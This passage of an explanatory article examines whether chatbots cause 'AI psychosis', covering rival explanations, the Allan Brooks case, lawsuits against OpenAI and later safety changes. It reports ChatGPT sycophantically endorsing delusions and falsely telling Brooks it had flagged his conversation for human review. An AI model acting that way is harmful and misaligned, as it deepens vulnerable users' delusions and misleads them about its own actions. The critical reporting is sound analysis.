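The simplest alternative explanation is that people who were going to become ill anyway happened to be using a chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long drawn books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. Unlike a film, though, a chatbot answers. Morrin told Scientific American that its responses create a feedback loop, whereas the idea of radios or satellites alone was enough to inspire earlier delusions. This is a good reason to expect chatbots to be worse, but it doesn't show that any particular person would have stayed well without one.

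Mania is perhaps the most serious rival explanation. It brings energy, grand ideas, rapid talk and little need for sleep, so someone in its early stages might well send a chatbot hundreds of messages in the middle of the night. Heavy chatbot use would then be a symptom, but it could also be a cause, because long conversations can keep people awake and lost sleep can bring on mania. Both may be happening by the time a family notices.

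Drugs raise a similar problem. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a case in which "AI psychosis" occurred alongside substance-induced psychosis, and the son of the woman Dex supported by text was using methamphetamine. Nicholls and colleagues note that documented cases have also involved earlier psychotic or mood disorders, isolation and disrupted sleep, though some of the people affected had no psychiatric history.

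Some of these explanations are compatible with Brisson's. Stress can bring on psychosis in a vulnerable person, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that chatbots may add to the risk by encouraging withdrawal from other people and by disturbing sleep, since they are always available. A chatbot could then be part of the cause of psychosis even in someone who was highly vulnerable, just as a flashing light can cause a seizure in someone with epilepsy. Research is still at an early stage. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in the review, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots.

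### Triggering, worsening or accompanying

A chatbot can cause illness by triggering it or by worsening it. It triggers an illness if the person would not have become ill at that time without it. It worsens one if the person was already ill, or becoming so, and the conversations made the delusion firmer, longer-lasting or more dangerous. In other cases, the illness would have taken the same course anyway, and the chatbot supplied only the subject matter of the delusion.

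The evidence is strongest that chatbots can worsen existing delusions. The logs contain many replies that endorse delusions, and the model tests show that some chatbots do the same when researchers control the conversation. Psychiatrists avoid confirming delusions because they expect confirmation to strengthen them. PsyPost reports that a Danish analysis of thousands of health records also found cases where chatbots appeared to have reinforced false beliefs. Moore and colleagues put the number of patients a chatbot may have harmed at 38. The records are clinicians' notes about people already receiving psychiatric care, so they can't show how those patients would have fared without a chatbot, or how often chatbots trigger a first illness.

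Chatbot flattery probably does trigger delusions in some people. Neither Jim nor the young man in Østergaard's case report had a known history of psychosis. A few such cases are reason to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show how common it is, and neither does the project's 60% figure. In some cases the chatbot presumably accompanied the illness without contributing to it, but these are hard to identify because their chat logs could look much like those of cases the chatbot triggered.

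Nicholls and colleagues suggest one way a chatbot might trigger delusions in someone with no obvious vulnerability. A chatbot that mainly agrees may be most dangerous to people who already lean towards a false belief, but one that invents new material, as Grok did, could lead people who trust it enough into ideas they would never have had otherwise. They compare this to coercive influence and cult dynamics, which is close to how Brisson describes it. The hypothesis is so far based on one simulated conversation.

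## Lawsuits, safeguards and the response to OpenAI's changes

A California court may eventually have to decide whether a chatbot caused the delusions of Allan Brooks, the Ontario recruiter who became the project's first employee. His delusions are among the best documented of those connected with the project because he kept the conversation and let outsiders read it.

### Three weeks in May 2025

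Brooks had used ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce. In May 2025 his son wanted a simple explanation of pi, so Brooks asked the chatbot for one. The Hustle reports that the conversation moved on to number theory, physics and new ways of modelling the world with mathematics. After eight hours, he asked whether he was crazy. ChatGPT answered that he sounded like someone whose questions "stretch the edges of human understanding".

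Brooks came to believe that he had created an equation that could bring down the global financial system. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later reviewed the transcript with Brooks's permission. It is more than a million words long, longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT also persuaded Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, that the fate of the world was in his hands, and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

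At the chatbot's urging, he tried to warn the authorities, including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but they didn't respond. He stopped eating, his work suffered and he saw less of his sons. ChatGPT told him that other people didn't understand how close he was to greatness.

Brooks's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, say he spent more than 300 hours on this over 21 days. (The Hustle says 30 days and Adler "nearly a month".) If the lawyers are right, he averaged over 14 hours a day, so lost sleep may have contributed in his case too.

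He lost his certainty after the authorities did not reply and Gemini answered that the theory was impossible. Gemini's answer probably helped because it was not influenced by three weeks of earlier conversation.

Brooks told ChatGPT that he felt betrayed and demanded accountability. He recalls it replying, in effect, that keeping the user engaged was its first priority at all costs. The reply is poor evidence of how OpenAI designed it, because a chatbot has no special information about its maker's priorities and this one went on to make several false statements about itself.

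### What Adler found in the transcript

When Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation immediately, ChatGPT said it would escalate the matter internally for review. When he asked whether that was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

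ChatGPT had made this up. It can't start a human review or detect whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation, and OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler by email. This is probably the firmest finding in the case, because the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote and OpenAI agrees that it was false. Adler mentions a case similar to Brooks's, in which a distressed user who died in April 2025 had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

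Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the full transcript. After an automated exchange, support sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored. He replied that he was reporting harm and wanted someone in safety or legal to see it. Support answered that chatbots can make mistakes and suggested that he give bad responses a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had read them.

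Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. These tools, called classifiers, sort text into categories, such as replies that agree too readily. The flags suggest that the company had the means to notice at least part of the problem, but they don't show that the tools were running on his conversation in May or that a flag would have reached a person. It would also help to know how often the tools flag harmless conversations, since a classifier that flags a large share of all chats would be little use for finding the dangerous ones.

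Adler recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features, testing regularly whether it describes them honestly, and staffing support teams to handle people in crisis. He accepts that the staffing would be expensive because OpenAI receives so many messages. These measures seem worthwhile whatever caused Brooks's delusion, because a chatbot should not falsely tell anyone, including someone who was already ill, that help is coming.

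### The seven lawsuits

In March 2025, before Brooks asked about pi, Brisson contacted Meetali Jain, a lawyer who heads the Tech Justice Law Project in Washington. Jain was already suing Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, over the death of a 14-year-old boy. She told Patriquin that she first checked whether Brisson was legitimate, and that it took them a while to work out how to collaborate.

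Brooks was one of the Reddit users Brisson sent a questionnaire to. They bonded over both being Canadian, and Brisson told Brooks about his own relative. Brooks said Brisson was the first person he had talked to who "knew exactly what I was talking about". The project later referred Brooks to Jain and her colleague Sarah Kay Wiley. It referred other people too, but it is unclear how many became plaintiffs.

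On November 6, 2025, Jain's organisation and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in California against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The lawyers summarised the suits in the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Relatives brought four, over the deaths of Zane Shamblin (23), Joe Ceccanti (48), Amaurie Lacey (17) and Joshua Enneking (32). Brooks (48), Hannah Madden (32) and Jacob Irwin (30) sued over their own injuries.

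The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable testing, failed to warn people about it, and designed it in ways that foster dependence. They object to features including its memory for personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, sycophancy and tendency to prolong conversations. Irwin's case resembles Brooks's. Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), that ChatGPT assured Irwin he had discovered how to bend time and had surpassed Galileo, Turing and Einstein, and that hospitals later held him involuntarily more than once.

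These are all allegations. The lawyers go well beyond the research when they write, as though it were settled, that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They also attribute all the cases, including the four deaths, to "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not a standard diagnosis. The lawyers had to persuade a judge that the cases raise common questions, and a shared label suits that purpose, but it is of little use for understanding what was wrong with each person.

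Brooks alleges that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years and then changed without warning (Fortune, 2025). His lawyers trace the change to the release of GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, about a year before his spiral, so the release alone can't explain the timing. Later updates might explain it. The chatbot might also have behaved in much the same way earlier if he had talked to it about new mathematics instead of recipes.

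### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI first called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. In July 2026 it told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that it had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress, calms sensitive conversations and points people to support. OpenAI did not address in either statement whether ChatGPT caused Brooks's delusion.

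OpenAI's legal arguments are clearer in other cases. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, it argued that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). According to the National Law Review, OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service" and not a product. This matters because strict liability, which generally applies only to products, would require Brooks to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that OpenAI was careless. If a judge agrees that ChatGPT is a service, Brooks could still sue for negligence, which is harder to prove.

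The National Law Review also expects OpenAI to rely on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. This defence looks weaker because ChatGPT writes its own replies. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have already rejected this defence for chatbots.

Causation may be the hardest part for Brooks to prove. In a California civil case, a plaintiff generally has to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one. A jury could therefore find for Brooks even if it thought stress or lost sleep had also contributed. Such a verdict would not show how often chatbots cause delusions in other people.

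On February 3, 2026, the court granted the petition to coordinate 12 suits under one judge and paused them until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported the petition, and the Raine family opposed it. Coordination lets one judge manage the suits' shared issues without merging them into one case, although Tech Justice Law says the court "consolidated" Brooks's suit.

By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court the number could reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thinks the litigation could last years. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August and told its members to avoid undue disagreement and delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice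 Law (2026) announced three more suits, which it expected to become part of the same proceeding. Two allege AI-induced psychosis.

No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT harmed Brooks. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

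### What Brisson wants

Brisson expects change to start in the courts, with governments making it mandatory later. His prediction of "the next mass tort" has held up well, since the plaintiffs' lawyers now use "mass tort" in their filings. He compared the chatbot companies to cigarette and car makers, which he said had blamed victims and rushed out products without safeguards. OpenAI's argument about misuse in the Raine case is close to the victim-blaming he described.

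The comparison with cigarettes is weaker when it comes to evidence. Researchers had compared smokers with non-smokers for decades before tobacco companies agreed to pay large settlements, and nobody has done similar research on heavy chatbot users. The two products also need different remedies, because no one has found a way to make cigarettes safe, while some chatbots handle delusions far better than others in tests. Cars are probably a better comparison, since people kept driving them but governments came to require seat belts and crash tests.

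Governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On October 14, eight more US states sued, alleging among other things that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced their delusions. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they are relying on consumer protection law, as states did in a case that won $942 million from Meta. Brisson predicted roughly this route, though there is no sign that his project prompted it. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found that the eight suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they are not fully independent.

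A settlement can end a lawsuit before a court decides whether a chatbot caused harm, which is the question that interests Brisson. Character.AI has settled the claims that families brought over injuries to minors, so no jury will decide them. If OpenAI settles too, Brooks might receive compensation while the evidence about his case stays private. A long case could reveal more, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents through discovery. The National Law Review expects them to seek OpenAI's safety evaluations and its records of attempts to make the model misbehave.

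Brisson has been much less specific about what governments should require. Early on, he approached policymakers in Canada and the United States and found that they knew about the problem but lacked proper research. He has not publicly named the lawmakers or, it seems, backed a particular bill. In January 2026 he spoke in Montreal at a policy conference held by Mila, a Quebec AI research institute. BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact* quotes him on breaking the stigma about who is affected and describes his support groups and data collection, but does not report him calling for a particular rule.

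At the same event, Helen Hayes, a policy researcher at McGill University, called for a duty to design safety into models and for an institution able to evaluate chatbots before the public uses them. Canada had no law regulating AI models at the time, because its main bill had died a year earlier when Parliament was prorogued.

In interviews Brisson talks about accountability, public awareness and educational tools, and he has wondered about creating a "safe" social media. These general aims leave open how he would answer harder questions, such as whether a chatbot should end a conversation after several hours, or whether a company should alert a relative when a user seems delusional. Both measures might have helped Brooks, but they would also affect many people who are well. The project's cases could help answer these questions if the project recorded when each conversation began to go wrong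 and whether anything interrupted it.

### Has ChatGPT become safer?

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since Brooks's spiral. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65 to 80% fewer undesired responses in conversations about mental health. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By October 2026 it had also added parental controls, reminders to take a break, and a version of ChatGPT with stricter protections for teenagers. Brisson says that new cases continue to arrive and that cases involving Grok are rising.

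The company's figure measures replies that fall short of its own standard rather than people harmed, and harm could have fallen by more or by less. For example, a chatbot that used to endorse a false belief in 90% of its replies might now do so in 27%, a reduction of 70%. If each reply were independent of the others, the chance of ten endorsements in a row would drop from about 35% to about two in a million, and spirals might almost disappear. But replies within a conversation are not independent. If the remaining failures are concentrated in a few long conversations, the users in those conversations may be no safer than before, and an average across all replies wouldn't show this.

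Brisson's claims have a different weakness, which is that the project may not learn of a case until months after the spiral began. A new report in summer 2026 can therefore describe a conversation with GPT-4o from the year before. More Grok cases could mean that Grok has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that press coverage of Grok users has led others to come forward. Grok's poor results in the model tests make Brisson's claim about it more believable, but he has not published a count of cases by chatbot and date.

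Both sides could be right. ChatGPT could be safer per conversation while cases continue among its hundreds of millions of users, and some people at risk may have moved to other chatbots. The model tests support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT's replies are safer, but no one has yet shown that delusions among users have fallen as a result.

New lawsuits can't resolve the question either, because Tech Justice Law ties the coordinated cases to the design and release of GPT-4o, and people often sue long after an injury.

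If GPT-4o was an unusually strong cause of spirals, the number of ChatGPT spirals that began after its retirement in February 2026 should have fallen sharply. The project could check this fairly simply by recording the month each spiral started and the model involved. It would have to wait for late reports and allow for publicity, but the result would be more informative than another running total of cases.

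### Is the project a neutral source?

The project refers some of the people it supports to lawyers, and its first employee is suing OpenAI for damages. Patriquin says the project aims to help force AI companies to change by showing the harm they cause, so it is not neutral.

This could affect the evidence even if everyone involved is honest. OpenAI's lawyers could well argue that the support group shaped a plaintiff's account, because newcomers hear how other members explain their spirals. The profiles of Brisson mention no referral fees, but money from law firms or settlements would make the conflict of interest much more serious.

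Referrals can also make the evidence look broader than it is. Jain estimates that around 250 people have contacted her organisation since May 2024 about harm they attribute to chatbots. The project sends people to her, so some of them are presumably among its own cases too. The two totals therefore can't be added together or treated as separate confirmation.

The Human Line Project was collecting these cases when almost nobody else was. Simona Gandrabur, who leads Mila's AI Safety Studio, told BetaKit that her team's biggest challenge was getting real-world data on how conversations drift toward psychosis. OpenAI had far more of this data, but it is now a defendant and has reason to be careful about what it releases. Without the project, the Stanford researchers would have had many fewer logs to study.

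This justifies the project's existence better than it supports its conclusions. The defence has also weakened since 2025, because psychiatrists have begun publishing case reports and searching health records. How much the project's partiality matters depends on the claim. A complete chat log records what the chatbot wrote, whoever supplied it, so Adler's finding about the false escalation is solid even though Brooks works for the project and is suing. The reliability of a claim that someone was healthy beforehand depends much more on who makes it.
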